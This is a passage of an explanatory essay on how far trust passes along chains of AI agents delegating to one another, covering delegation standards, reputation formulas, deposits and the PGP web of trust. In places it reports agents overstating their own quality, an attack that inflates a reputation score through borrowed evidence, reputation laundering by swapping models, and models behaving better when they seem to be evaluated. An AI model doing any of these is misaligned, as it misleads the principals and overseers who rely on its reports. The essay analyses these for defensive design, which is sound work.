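# When AI agents vouch for other AI agents: how far trust can be passed along a delegation chain

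## What is passed on when one agent vouches for another

An AI agent is an AI system that acts toward a goal someone has set for it, for example by calling software tools, making payments or giving work to others. Those others may also be agents, and they may pass the work on again. The person or organisation they all act for is the principal. The agents a task passes through, from the principal to whoever finally carries it out, form a delegation chain, and each handover from one agent to the next is a hop.

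One agent vouches for another when it indicates that the other is fit for some task. It can do this with a rating or an explicit recommendation, but hiring also counts, because it in effect recommends the hired agent to everyone further up the chain. So a principal can come to depend on an agent it never chose because its own agent vouched for it. Computer scientists have argued since the 1990s about when that is reasonable. They mostly had people, computers and the holders of encryption keys in mind, but much of the argument also applies to AI agents.

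### Where agents hire agents

Several public standards now make such chains easy to build. Agent2Agent (A2A), for example, is a messaging standard that lets agents from different makers find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate without a human in between. More than 150 organisations back the standard, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026), and it runs in production in banking, supply chains and phone assistants. Connecting a new agent can take little setup. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes how a customer's administrator at Eon, a cloud data company, can paste a web address and some credentials into the company's assistant, after which the next question may go to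 an agent whose code Eon will never see.

For payments there is x402, a standard that builds payment into ordinary web requests, so that a program can pay for data as it fetches them. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched a body of 40 member organisations in July to run it. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's traffic between May 2025 and 21 April 2026 at 109.6 million transactions worth about 15.0 million dollars, leaving out test and wash activity. That is a lot of payments and very little money, about 14 cents each. (Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent, which its own totals do not bear out.)

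Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a draft standard for finding and checking unfamiliar agents through public registers on a blockchain. It describes one register of identities, one of client feedback and one of independent checks on agents' work. The contracts have been live on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' payments. But *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), a survey from June, found no working register of independent checks on the main networks it studied, so a buyer there could look up little more than identities and client feedback.

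### One purchase, four agents

Suppose a firm gives its purchasing agent 1,000 dollars to get a market report. The purchasing agent hires a broker agent, which hires an analyst agent, which buys data from a seller agent the firm has never heard of. The firm is the principal, and three hops separate the agent it chose from the agent whose data it will use.

At least three things can pass down this chain: permission to act, such as spending some of the 1,000 dollars or reading the firm's files; belief that the next agent is competent and honest; and responsibility, the duty to answer for the result. In an actual chain, any of the three can pass without the others, but they are easy to confuse because an ordinary hire seems to carry all three at once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, includes all three in its definition of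 delegation, which assigns tasks and also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with some mechanism for establishing trust. That is a fair account of what good delegation should include.

An agent can give another agent permission to act without having any opinion of its judgement. The purchasing agent may give the broker a payment credential simply because only the broker has an account at the data market, and the broker's terms may disclaim all liability. A valid credential also does not settle whether a given purchase belongs to the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a specific request. The credential does not cover what the broker sends back either, because it records a permission at the moment of issue and need not have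 any tie to what the agent later produces. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore proposes signed records of each output. Such a signature would let the firm trace a bad table to whoever released it, but would not ensure that the table is correct.

An agent can also pass on belief alone. The broker may tell the purchasing agent that the analyst is excellent, and the purchasing agent may accept this, without anybody giving the analyst money or offering to cover its mistakes. Similarly, a client can post feedback in an *ERC-8004* register as a score from 0 to 100 without granting spending power or taking on liability.

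An agent can also take responsibility for another without believing it trustworthy, as insurers routinely do. The company that runs the broker might price the risk and agree to cover any loss on the report, including losses from bad data, without having looked at the seller. The firm could then sensibly use the seller's data while having no view of the seller. The computer scientist Bruce Christianson allows for this in *Living in an Impossible World* (2013), which distinguishes trusting someone from believing them trustworthy. One of his examples is a person who trusts a counterparty because an underwriter will bear the loss.

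Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility in a longer chain should follow the contracts. If A hires B, B hires C, and C's work causes a loss, A claims against B, and B then claims against C. B cannot excuse itself by blaming its subcontractor. They recognize that no human user can be expected to audit the fifth subcontractor, and that the result may be what they call an accountability vacuum. They therefore propose a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. If the broker in the example is the firebreak, responsibility ends with the broker, although permission to spend still passes to the analyst.

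Visa notes that when an agent buys the wrong thing, it is unclear whether the blame should fall on the merchant, the model's developer, the platform's operator or the user who delegated the purchase. There is also no established way to reverse a payment that has gone through several agents. The firm may be able to trace its money through all three hops and still have nobody to claim from.

### Doing the work and choosing who does it

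Belief must also be divided by what an agent is trusted to do. In the standard example, from the computer scientist Audun Jøsang's *Trust and Reputation Systems* (2007), Alice trusts Bob to look after her child, and Bob trusts Eric as a mechanic for his car. It doesn't follow that Alice should trust Eric with her child or her car. But if Bob has repeatedly shown Alice that he knows about car maintenance, and he names Eric when she asks for a good mechanic, she has some reason to trust Eric with her car.

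The kind of trust that Alice has in Bob has changed. Task trust, which Jøsang calls functional trust, is confidence that an agent will do a given task well and honestly. Referral trust is confidence that an agent judges other agents well and reports its judgement honestly. For trust to pass from one end of a chain to the other, Jøsang requires the last link to be task trust and every earlier link to be referral trust. The subject of the last link must also fall within the subject of every earlier one. For example, if Alice trusts Bob's advice on cars, she can rely on his recommendation of someone to change a tyre, but not of a babysitter.

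Very little of the evidence that a firm normally has about its agents bears on these conditions. Suppose the purchasing agent has placed 500 orders with known suppliers and got every one right. That record is good evidence for task trust, but it is almost no evidence of whether the agent can tell a good broker from a bad one, because it never had to choose a broker. Tomašev and colleagues make the same point about permissions, observing that an agent may be able and entitled to do a task itself but know too little to judge whether others can. They suggest that such an agent consult an outside verifier before it delegates further.

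The same split applies to supervision. In a chain from A to B to C, A often has no contract with C and cannot see C's work, so Tomašev and colleagues propose that B monitor C and send A a signed report. A then monitors B's ability to monitor C. This arrangement relies on referral trust, and it works only as well as B's checking does. They also propose that a trusted third party certify B's monitoring, which may well help, but the firm then needs grounds for trusting the certifier.

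### Why trust does not pass on by default

A relation is transitive if, whenever A has it to B and B has it to C, A has it to C. "Taller than" is transitive. Security researchers often assumed, and sometimes claimed to prove, that trust is transitive too. In *Why isn't trust transitive?*, Christianson and Harbison (1997) disagreed. Their main objection was that if trust passes on automatically, B can add to the things A trusts without A's consent, and sometimes without A's knowledge. In the purchasing chain, the analyst's choice of seller would change whom the firm trusts without anyone at the firm hearing of it.

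What Christianson calls reliance does pass on automatically. If the firm relies on the purchasing agent, which relies on the broker, and so on down to the seller, then the firm relies on the seller whether it knows this or not. Reliance need not involve trust if the firm can check what it is told, for example by comparing the seller's figures with published accounts. Reliance becomes a problem when the firm depends on an agent three hops away, cannot check its work, and has thought about trust only as far as the first agent.

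Christianson also rejects a plausible proof that trust must be transitive. He treats "Alice trusts Bob about X" as a rule of inference: if Alice believes that Bob says X, then Alice believes X. (For software, he suggests reading "believes" as "is authorised to act as if", which avoids any question about what a program thinks.) The proof supposes that Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol, and Carol tells Alice X. Alice reasons that Bob would believe X if he knew what Carol had said, because he trusts her. Since Alice regards Bob as competent, she concludes that she should believe X too, and so she ends up trusting Carol.

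One sign of the flaw is that the argument never uses Bob's honesty and would work just as well if he were a liar. It wrongly assumes that Carol would have told Bob the same thing, in the same sense, as she told Alice. In Christianson's counterexample, Carol keeps a spare copy of Bob's secret key. She faces a shutdown while Bob is offline, so she asks Alice to tell him that his key is a certain number. Alice believes the number is the key, but Bob knows, from an arrangement Alice has never heard of, that the message means Carol has destroyed her copy. Bob was right to trust Carol, and he did nothing to betray Alice's trust in him, yet Alice still holds a false belief.

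Schifter ran into something close to this at Eon. A term such as "active customer" can properly mean different things to different teams, so the right answer depends on who is asking, and A2A has no standard place to say who that is. One agent also passes a claim such as "tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" to the next without saying which tables it came from, how old they are or how success was defined, and the receiving agent repeats it as fact. Her team wrote its own extension to carry that information. Without something like it, a figure that was correct for the analyst's purposes could reach the firm unchanged and be wrong for the firm's purposes.

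A vouch can go wrong in the same way even when everyone is honest. In another of Christianson's cases, Alice trusts Bob to recommend a garage. He recommends Carol's, which has always given him excellent service because Carol would like to go out with him, and Alice gets a worse deal. Likewise, an analyst agent that buys from one seller every day might get fresher data than the firm would on a single order.

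The garage case is awkward for Jøsang because it seems to meet both of his conditions. Alice has referral trust in Bob about garages, Bob has task trust in Carol, and the subject is car repair throughout. Strictly, the second condition fails, because Bob's experience was of "repairing Bob's car", which is a different subject from "repairing Alice's car". But this is hard to use in advance, since Bob doesn't know that the distinction matters and no rating form records it. Jøsang's conditions are better read as a test that a chain must pass before it deserves any weight, with the fit between the voucher's experience and the principal's purpose still to be checked.

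Jøsang and Christianson are closer on the main question than they first appear. Jøsang calls trust "only conditionally transitive", and Christianson lets Alice accept what Bob passes on, provided she makes that decision herself. Businesses have to act on recommendations, but the firm should avoid a system in which it trusts by default any agent the broker trusts.

### Two things called attenuation

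If trust can sometimes pass along a chain, it presumably weakens on the way. People who write about agents call this weakening "attenuation". Security writers use the same word for something else, and confusing the two could lead to serious mistakes.

Trust decay is a rule that counts a vouch for less the more hops away it comes from. The intuition is sound because, as Jøsang says, trust that Alice derives through others can be at most as strong as that of the last person to recommend. If the firm multiplies its confidence by 0.8 at every hop, about half is left after three hops (0.512), but the choice of 0.8 is arbitrary. *Trust Transitivity and Conditional Belief Reasoning* argues more broadly that every mathematical operator proposed for passing trust along a chain must be considered ad hoc.

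Under permission narrowing, an agent can pass on only part of the permissions it holds. For example, the purchasing agent might let the broker spend 600 of the 1,000 dollars, and the broker might let the analyst spend 300. A payment system that enforces those limits will block any spending by the analyst above 300 dollars, no matter how strongly anyone has vouched for the analyst. The 300-dollar limit restricts what the analyst can do, unlike the 0.512, which estimates how the seller will behave.

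A reputation score and a spending limit cannot replace each other. *AgentValve* warns that a buying agent that turns a reputation score directly into a payment may put any amount of money at risk, because the score contains no limit. A strict 300-dollar limit does not make the data accurate, and a firm that sets its prices using a bad report could lose far more than the report cost.

For the firm, then, relying on such a chain comes down to a series of decisions, roughly in this order:

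1. What stands behind a single vouch, such as the broker's word for the analyst?
2. How much weight is left when a vouch arrives through several agents, and what if different routes disagree?
3. Should the firm use a score calculated over a whole population of agents, and if so, which agents should the calculation trust at the outset?
4. How much could one party gain by inventing identities that vouch for one another?
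5. Are the agents that vouch independent witnesses, or copies of one model that will tend to make the same mistakes?
6. Which permissions may each agent hand on?
7. How many hops should the firm allow, how many further agents may each one hire, and how much can the firm afford to lose?

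## Judging a single vouch: what stands behind it

Suppose the broker tells the purchasing agent that the analyst is excellent at market reports. The broker could send the same message whether it had seen fifty of the analyst's reports or copied a line from the analyst's agent card. Before the firm can weigh this vouch against others, it has to ask what makes the statement likely to be true and who bears the loss if it is false.

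### Six kinds of backing

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts what backs trust in agent protocols into six kinds. The paper covers trust in agents generally, but the same six kinds of backing can support a vouch.

| Backing | What it shows | How someone can fake it, or how it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Claim: an agent's description of itself | What the agent or its owner wants others to believe | Overstating costs nothing, and a language model may describe abilities it lacks |
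| Brief: a signed credential or endorsement | That a known issuer endorsed the agent for something | The issuer is careless or compromised, the credential outlives the good behaviour, or someone applies it to a different kind of work |
| Proof: cryptographic or hardware evidence | That a particular action or computation took place | The owner proves only the favourable steps, or attacks the hardware that produces the evidence |
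| Stake: a deposit that the agent's side can lose | That somebody has money at risk | The owner colludes with whoever judges disputes, or cheats because the gain exceeds the deposit |
| Reputation: ratings from earlier clients | How past jobs went, according to the raters | Invented clients, colluding raters, or good work on small jobs followed by cheating on a large one |
| Constraint: technical limits on what the agent can do | The most damage it can do through the restricted channels | The agent escapes the restrictions or misuses a channel that they leave open |

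On this list, a bare vouch is a claim, even though one agent makes it about another. If the broker signs the vouch, it becomes a brief, but the signature only shows that the broker made the statement. Whether the firm should believe the broker about analysts is still a question of referral trust.

Proofs are the strongest backing for whatever they cover, but their coverage is limited. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard from Google, PayPal and others, a signed "mandate" sets out what an agent may buy on a user's behalf. The mandate proves that the user authorised the purchase, but not that the agent reasoned well in choosing what to buy.

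Constraint differs from the other kinds of backing because a limit on the analyst's spending is not evidence about the analyst. Hu and Rong call this kind of backing "a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it".

Language models also weaken some backings that work fairly well for people. An agent with a long and deserved record may follow instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection), and the firm could not predict this from the agent's ratings.

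Hu and Rong conclude that no single backing is enough, and they propose tiers based on risk. For a public, read-only query, an agent's own claims are enough. For small, reversible payments, they want signed instructions and a small refundable bond. Where the consequences are serious, they want proofs or several independent checkers, along with a deposit or insurance sized to the worst-case loss. Reputation can help rank candidates at that level but never replaces the checks. The advice is sensible, but it rests on argument rather than testing. It is also hard to apply to a market report, because a cryptographic proof can't establish that an analysis is sound.

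### Agents that grade themselves

A broker can most easily learn about an unfamiliar agent from the agent's own claims. Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, tested what happens when a router (a program that assigns tasks to agents) relies on such claims.

The main test was a simulation with ten agents whose true quality ranged from 0.45 to 0.95. Seven reported their quality accurately, to within 0.02. The other three overstated it by 0.35 to 0.45, which gave them the highest self-reported scores. Each selection method then assigned 100 tasks. Picking agents at random gave an average quality of 0.68, while picking the agent with the highest self-reported score gave 0.55. Picking by score did worse because it chose an overstating agent every time, while random picking chose one a quarter of the time. Prakash calls this result the provenance paradox.

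A third router, which used "attested" scores, reached 0.95, but the simulation gave it the true quality of every agent. The 0.95 is therefore the score with perfect knowledge, and a router using real certificates would score lower. Prakash acknowledges that the proposal includes no actual attestation system.

The paradox also appears only under some conditions. Prakash varied the share of agents that overstated their quality, the size of the overstatement and the number of agents. Choosing by self-reported scores did worse than choosing at random in 10 of 36 combinations, mostly those where at least 30 per cent of the agents overstated their quality by a medium or large amount. When fewer agents exaggerated, or they exaggerated less, self-reported scores could still beat random choice.

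Prakash also ran a small test with real models: Claude Sonnet, the weaker Claude Haiku, and a copy of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted copy claimed the highest quality. On ten reasoning tasks, marked out of 10, the router that relied on these claims scored 8.90, while random choice scored 9.30. The attested router, which always chose Sonnet, also scored 9.30, so choosing the best model was no better than choosing at random. Sonnet also judged the answers. We can't learn much about the size of the effect from ten tasks and a gap of 0.4.

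Even without the experiment, we can see that if a buyer always takes the highest claim, the agent whose owner exaggerates most gets the work, and honest owners have a reason to exaggerate too. A vouch from another agent avoids this only if the voucher's interests differ from those of the agent's owner. If the analyst's owner pays the broker a commission, or one company runs both, the vouch is little better than the analyst's own claim.

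Prakash suggests labeling every quality score by its origin: the agent's own claim, observation of its work in use, a third party's attestation or an external benchmark. The firm could easily ask for the same label on a vouch. If a broker took its "excellent" rating from the analyst's agent card, its vouch adds nothing to the analyst's own claim.

### Good at what?

A record can be perfectly genuine and still concern the wrong kind of work. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, examine this for tasks whose results a program can check. They want a separate trust score for each agent at each skill. The difficulty is that an agent may have done only a few jobs of any one kind, so they let the score borrow evidence from related skills:

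trust in an agent for a skill = Σ (w × n × o) ÷ Σ (w × n)

The sums run over all the skills on the agent's record. For each skill, n is the number of jobs the agent has done in it, o is the average result of those jobs from 0 to 1, and w is how much that evidence should count toward the skill being judged. Evidence from the skill being judged always has a weight of 1. If every other skill has a weight of 0, no evidence is borrowed, and if they all have a weight of 1, the agent gets a single overall score.

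Say the analyst has written 2 market reports with an average score of 0.5 and done 40 data-cleaning jobs with an average of 0.9. Its overall average is 0.88. If each data-cleaning job counts a tenth as much as a report, the estimate for reports is (1 + 3.6) ÷ (2 + 4), or about 0.77. The choice of weight matters a great deal here, because giving data cleaning too much weight can make a mediocre report writer look good.

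To see whether skill-specific scores help in practice, Xia and Wang reanalysed published results from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated everyday apps. The 14 agents differed in their models and surrounding software, and the 168 tasks covered seven apps. Sending every task to the best overall agent gave an average score of 0.743. Using the best agent for each app gave 0.784, and choosing the best agent for each task would have given 0.933. Different agents scored highest on phone, payment and music tasks.

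The gain was small, and on a harder set of 380 tasks it shrank to 0.010. Even these figures are probably too high, because the calculation picked and scored the winners on the same runs, and on the same data a separate winner for each app can never do worse than one winner for all of them. In simulations, the method helped most when agents differed widely, had done few jobs of each kind, and had related skills. The agents in current benchmarks are fairly alike and well tested, so a young market full of specialists might gain more.

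Attackers can also exploit borrowing. Among the honest AppWorld agents, results in a note-taking app and results on phone tasks were strongly correlated (0.86), so it seems reasonable to let one count toward the other. Xia and Wang added an agent with a perfect record at note-taking and no phone tasks. With a borrowing weight of 0.1 and a single note-taking job, its score for phone tasks is (0.1 × 1 × 1) ÷ (0.1 × 1), which is 1.0. The weight cancels out, so any weight above zero gives the same score.

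The router then sent phone tasks to an agent that couldn't do them. Regret, the gap in true ability between the best available agent and the one chosen, rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. One easy job was enough to cause this, and 24 easy jobs raised regret no further. The intruder also distorted the test of whether skill-specific scores were worth using, changing their apparent value from +0.19 to −0.06. A cautious operator might then have gone back to one overall score, which the intruder's perfect record would also have inflated.

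Attestation doesn't help, because nothing in the record is false. The agent did the note-taking job, and an auditor could honestly sign the result. The mistake was to infer from its note-taking that it could be trusted with phone tasks. Jøsang's condition that the subject must match along a chain is meant to prevent this. A scoring formula that uses results from one skill to score another relaxes that condition without anyone deciding to.

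Limiting the number of easy jobs that count also fails, because one is enough for the attack to work. Xia and Wang also tried setting the weights from the correlations in the data, which protects against borrowing between unrelated skills. This had no effect on the attack because these skills really were related. A zero-evidence gate did work, bringing regret back to 0. It blocks all borrowing for an agent until the agent has done at least one job in the skill itself.

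An attacker can get past the gate by attempting one phone task and failing it, but the failure lowers its score, so it needs many more easy jobs to compensate. In the test it needed 64. By the formula, 64 perfect note-taking jobs and one failure give 6.4 ÷ 7.4, or about 0.86, while a second failure lowers the score to 0.76. With two or more failures, the attack no longer succeeded within 64 jobs. The gate makes the attack take more work but doesn't rule it out, which is all Xia and Wang claim.

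The gate doesn't fix another weakness, which is that the formula doesn't account for how many jobs a record covers. One perfect result gives a score of 1.0, above an agent that has averaged 0.95 over a hundred jobs. An attacker that can complete a single easy phone task therefore passes the gate and goes to the top of the ranking. Requiring a minimum number of direct jobs would help, as would a score that starts low and rises as evidence accumulates.

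*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a stricter approach in which reputation doesn't carry over between types of work. Each agent has a separate "reputation card" for each type, and results count for more when they were checked more rigorously. In the paper's example, one agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, plus 10 security audits that only automated scanners checked. A newer agent has completed 50 debugging tasks and 30 security audits, and expert reviewers put its success rate on the audits at 85 per cent. For an audit of software that handles 10 million dollars, the system ignores the debugging and favours the newer agent. It could still consider the first agent if its owner put up a larger deposit.

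That seems the right choice, although 85 per cent over 30 audits is compatible with a true success rate of roughly 70 to 95 per cent. Separate cards keep out irrelevant evidence, but they also leave less evidence to go on. AgentReputation is also only a design. Chishti and colleagues report no experiments, and they say there is no standard way to describe types of checking or measure how strong each one is.

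The market report is a harder case because no program can mark it. It therefore falls outside the setting Xia and Wang studied, and the firm has to rely on someone's opinion of the analyst's earlier reports. A useful vouch would at least give the type of work, the number of jobs and who judged them. "Thirty market reports, twelve of them checked by a human specialist" is much better than "excellent", and it gives the firm something to verify.

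### What the name on a record refers to

All these records are attached to a name, and what is behind the name can change. An agent consists of a model, a prompt, some tools and often a store of memories, and its owner can replace any of them without renaming the agent. Sometimes a part changes without the owner knowing. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) describes how, on 10 September 2026, a provider retired the weights of a model called V4 Flash and began sending requests for that name to a successor, and callers could see no difference.

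*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) turns this into a general objection to agent reputation. It argues that reputation serves to punish as well as to inform future clients, and that the threat of punishment is much of what keeps people honest. For that to work, the rated party has to persist, behave consistently, deal with others repeatedly, remember what happened to it and care about losing its good name. Others have to be able to observe its conduct and learn from what happens to it, and a new identity has to be hard to obtain. People meet these conditions fairly well because each of us has one body and can't easily become someone else.

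They argue that language model agents do not. A model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so a bad rating does not change them. In one of their thought experiments, an operator writes into an agent's context that it has been to a "virtual jail". The agent may produce remorseful text, but the lesson disappears when the operator clears the context. Deleting an agent with a bad reputation is also no punishment if its owner can start an identical one seconds later.

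The paper describes several ways to exploit this. An owner might build a record with a good model and then switch to a cheap one under the same name, which Hu and colleagues call config-swap laundering. In clean-slate laundering, the owner drops a damaged name and starts again. Someone else might copy a trusted agent by querying it many times, alter the copy, and profit from its resemblance to the original. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to these agents, and that rules should instead limit and monitor what agents do.

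That conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Punishment doesn't need to affect the model if it affects the company that runs it. When the broker's ratings fall, its owner loses business and so has a reason to fix the prompt or replace the model. Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's services, which have identifiable operators. They worry that responsibility will become harder to assign as chains lengthen, and that some agents will have no owner. This is a good reason to refuse vouches from agents without owners, but not to ignore the records of agents that have them.

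A record can be informative even if it deters no one. A car's crash record is useful to buyers even though a car can't be deterred. Likewise, thirty good reports from an unchanged version of the analyst are evidence about the next report. Hu and colleagues' partial answer is that a model may behave well when it appears to be under evaluation and differently afterwards. The firm should therefore give more weight to results from ordinary paid work than to anything the agent could recognise as a test.

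One reply to the objection is to attach an agent's record to a specific version of the agent, not just to its name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes that each agent register a digest, a short fingerprint computed from its model weights, prompt template, tool permissions and safety policy. The entry also includes the verified identity of the user or institution behind the agent, and each new version gets its own entry. *Anumati* (2026), a scheme for recording agents' consent to policies, uses a similar fingerprint and triggers a new evaluation when the fingerprint changes. A financial service could require a new evaluation after any change, while a low-risk service might require one only when the version number changes.

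Both settings have problems. If every edit to the prompt resets the record, a well-maintained agent will never have a long one. If only declared new versions reset it, an owner who wants to swap the model quietly won't declare a new version. Memory makes this worse, because an agent that keeps notes on its work changes slightly after every job.

Fingerprints are also weaker when the owner rents the model from a provider, because the owner can record the model's name but can't inspect its weights. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) notes that an identical setup may behave differently because the provider has changed the model or a tool has returned different data. It recommends fixed model versions, stored tool responses and regular tests with the same set of prompts. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar test on nine models from seven providers, which replayed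 prompts and compared the wording of the answers. Simple measures of similarity identified the models with an F1 score above 0.87, where 1 would mean no misses and no false matches. Such a test would be a useful spot check on the analyst, though it wouldn't reveal that the analyst had started buying its data from someone else.

Another reply is to attach the record to an accountable owner, who stays the same when the model changes. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that nobody could safely deal with an agent if its principal could keep the gains from its deals and refuse liability for the harm. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent or control the risk. Its list of what the agent's provider would answer for includes actions outside the agent's permissions, missing logs and misleading compliance claims, but not recommending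 a bad agent. A firm that wants the broker's owner to answer for false vouches should therefore write this into the contract.

But contracts often limit how much the firm can recover. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's business terms of May 2025 and Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 cap liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm paying $50 a month could recover at most $600, whatever it had lost. The firm may also need logs that only the other side holds.

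### How much a false vouch must cost

A deposit avoids some of these difficulties, because the money is already there and nobody has to find the owner or win a lawsuit. Suppose the analyst's owner offers the broker's owner 200 dollars for a false recommendation, and clients discover false recommendations a quarter of the time. Honesty is the better policy for the broker's owner, in purely financial terms, only if

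chance of discovery × loss on discovery > gain from the false vouch.

Here 0.25 × loss must be more than 200 dollars, so dividing by the chance of discovery, a step that is easy to forget, shows that the loss must be more than 800 dollars. A 300-dollar deposit is too small to deter a 200-dollar bribe, because the cheat loses only 75 dollars on average.

The deposit need not cover the whole 800 dollars. If the broker has to return the bribe on discovery, that covers 200 of it. Lost future business also counts. *AME* (2026), a proposal for rewarding contributors to generative AI, shows formally that the deposit can be smaller when a cheat stands to lose more in later revenue. If discovery would cost the broker's owner 300 dollars in later commissions and the bribe is not returned, a deposit of just over 500 is enough.

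The chance of discovery is the hard number to estimate. If it is 5 per cent, the required loss rises to 4,000 dollars, and if it is zero, no deposit is large enough. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing markets of agents, sets minimum deposits with a similar inequality and estimates the chance of detection separately for each level of checking and type of attack. For timing manipulation, the estimates range from about zero under the weakest checking to over 90 per cent under the strongest. The design also accounts for agents that form coalitions to avoid detection.

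One deposit may also have to cover several vouches. Suppose the broker has put up 900 dollars and has nothing else to lose. A single false vouch gains 200 dollars and costs 225 on average, so it doesn't pay. Two at once gain 400 dollars. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that clients discover at least one is about 44 per cent. The broker can lose the 900 only once, so the average cost is about 394. Cheating now pays slightly, and it pays more with each further false vouch. A firm should therefore ask what else the same deposit covers.

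Hua and colleagues have built a working version of such a scheme. An agent's provider registers a promise that a program can check, such as "no payments to merchants outside this list", and deposits money in a blockchain contract to back it. Software records the agent's tool calls, and fingerprints of the records go to the user and the blockchain so that nobody can alter the records later without being detected. A user who suspects a violation files a claim and posts a bond. A verifier then checks the records, and the user gets paid if the agent broke the promise. If the provider doesn't produce matching records within three days, the user wins by default.

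Across three benchmarks, the system detected a violation in 63.6 per cent of the runs that contained one. The rate rose to 79.8 per cent when the agents' software recorded permissions and sensitive actions in a structured form. If false vouches were detected at the lower rate, a loss of about 315 dollars would be enough to deter the 200-dollar bribe.

They almost certainly aren't, because the scheme covers only violations that a program can establish from the records, and "the analyst is excellent" isn't a promise of that kind. The broker's owner could promise something narrower, such as that the broker will recommend only agents with a current audit certificate for the task. That promise would be checkable and worth having, but it wouldn't show whether an agent deserved its certificate. The scheme also doesn't cover work passed to agents without the recording software, which could include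 every agent after the broker in the firm's chain.

The system also wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of the runs that broke no promise. An honest broker that risked 800 dollars on each vouch and faced that error rate would lose about 54 dollars per vouch on average. Brokers that earn less than that per vouch would stop vouching, whether they were honest or not. The bond that users must post helps by discouraging baseless claims.

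### Late discoveries and new names

These calculations assume that the deposit is still held when a fault is discovered. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) describes a scheme against collusion among groups of robots and other embodied agents, which takes an "honesty deposit" from each agent and refunds it automatically when a well-behaved agent leaves. This is reasonable if misconduct shows up quickly. But the firm might not discover bad market data until it has set its prices and watched sales fall for six months, and by then the broker could have left with its deposit. If half of all discoveries came after the refund, the effective chance of discovery would drop from 25 to 12.5 per cent, and the required loss would double to 1,600 dollars. The simplest remedy is to hold the deposit after the last vouch for as long as faults of that kind normally take to appear.

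Lost commissions are a weaker penalty if the owner can register again under a new name. In the earlier example, they made up 300 dollars of the 800-dollar penalty. If the owner can win back most of that business within weeks, the loss may be only 50 dollars, and the deposit has to rise from 500 to 750 dollars to keep the total at 800.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that, in each period, either works honestly for a fee or steals part of the money clients have entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged or new identity. A good reputation brings in more business, which gives the agent more to lose but also more to steal, and either effect can be stronger.

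In their baseline figures, an honest agent earns 6 per cent of the business it handles, and a dishonest one can take 70 per cent. On 1,000 dollars of business per period, that is 60 dollars every period or 700 dollars once. If the agent values each period's income at 90 per cent of the previous period's, the honest income is worth 60 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 600 dollars in total, so stealing pays better. At 95 per cent it is worth 1,200 dollars, so honesty pays better. (This leaves out the costs and income of starting again, and it assumes that reputation changes slowly.) In the 90 per cent case, ten times the business raises the gain from stealing from 100 dollars to 1,000, so the broker with the best record could have the most reason to steal.

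A deposit can make honest work worth more than stealing. Suppose the agent has to put up 200 dollars for every 1,000 dollars of business, and tying up that money costs it 3 per cent per period. Stealing now brings in 500 dollars after the loss of the deposit, while honest work is worth 540. In most simulations of the same model, cheating was less attractive when the cheat had to start again from nothing than when it could keep its old name with a lower score, because starting again destroyed more of what it had built up. This suggests that the firm should worry less about new names themselves than about how quickly they can get valuable work.

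Marketplaces could respond by giving newcomers very little work until they have proved themselves. Hu and colleagues cite a result from economics that this is about the best a market can do when identities are free, though it holds back honest newcomers. A deposit is less of a burden on them because they get it back. But in Gatta and colleagues' model, agents that stay honest put less effort into their work as the required deposit rises, because tying up more money makes extra business less profitable. They advise setting the deposit as low as possible while still preventing cheating. That requires a decent estimate of the chance that cheating is discovered, which nobody seems to have measured for vouches.

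## Combining vouches along a path: the web of trust

The firm will often have more than one vouch to weigh. One broker may pass on a reviewer's opinion of the analyst, while a second broker passes on a different opinion. The firm then needs a rule for combining these into one judgement about an agent it has never dealt with. People who encrypt their email have used such a rule, called the web of trust, since the 1990s. Its failures are also useful to know about.

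### Signing a key and trusting its owner

PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is an email encryption program from 1991. Each user has a public key, which other people use to encrypt messages to that user and check their signatures. Anyone can make a key and put Chloe's name on it, so before Alice writes to Chloe, she has to find out whether the key is really Chloe's. If the two have never met, Alice can rely on Blake, who has met Chloe and signed her key to vouch that it belongs to her.

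GnuPG, a free program that works in the same way, separates a key's validity from trust in its owner. Validity is Alice's confidence that the key belongs to the person it names. Trust is her confidence that the owner checks other people's keys properly before signing them, which is referral trust for one narrow task. Alice can be certain that Blake's key is his and still think he would sign other people's keys without checking them. GnuPG's *Validating other keys on your public keyring* lists four levels of trust in an owner: unknown, none, marginal and full. Full trust means Blake's signature on a key is as good as Alice's own.

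By default, GnuPG accepts a key as valid if Alice has signed it herself, or if one fully trusted owner or three marginally trusted owners have signed it. The signers' own keys must already be valid, and the path of signatures from Alice to the new key can have at most five steps. Users can change these numbers. In the manual's example, the limit is three steps, so Alice can't validate Geoff's key, which is four steps away, even though she fully trusts Blake, Chloe and Elena.

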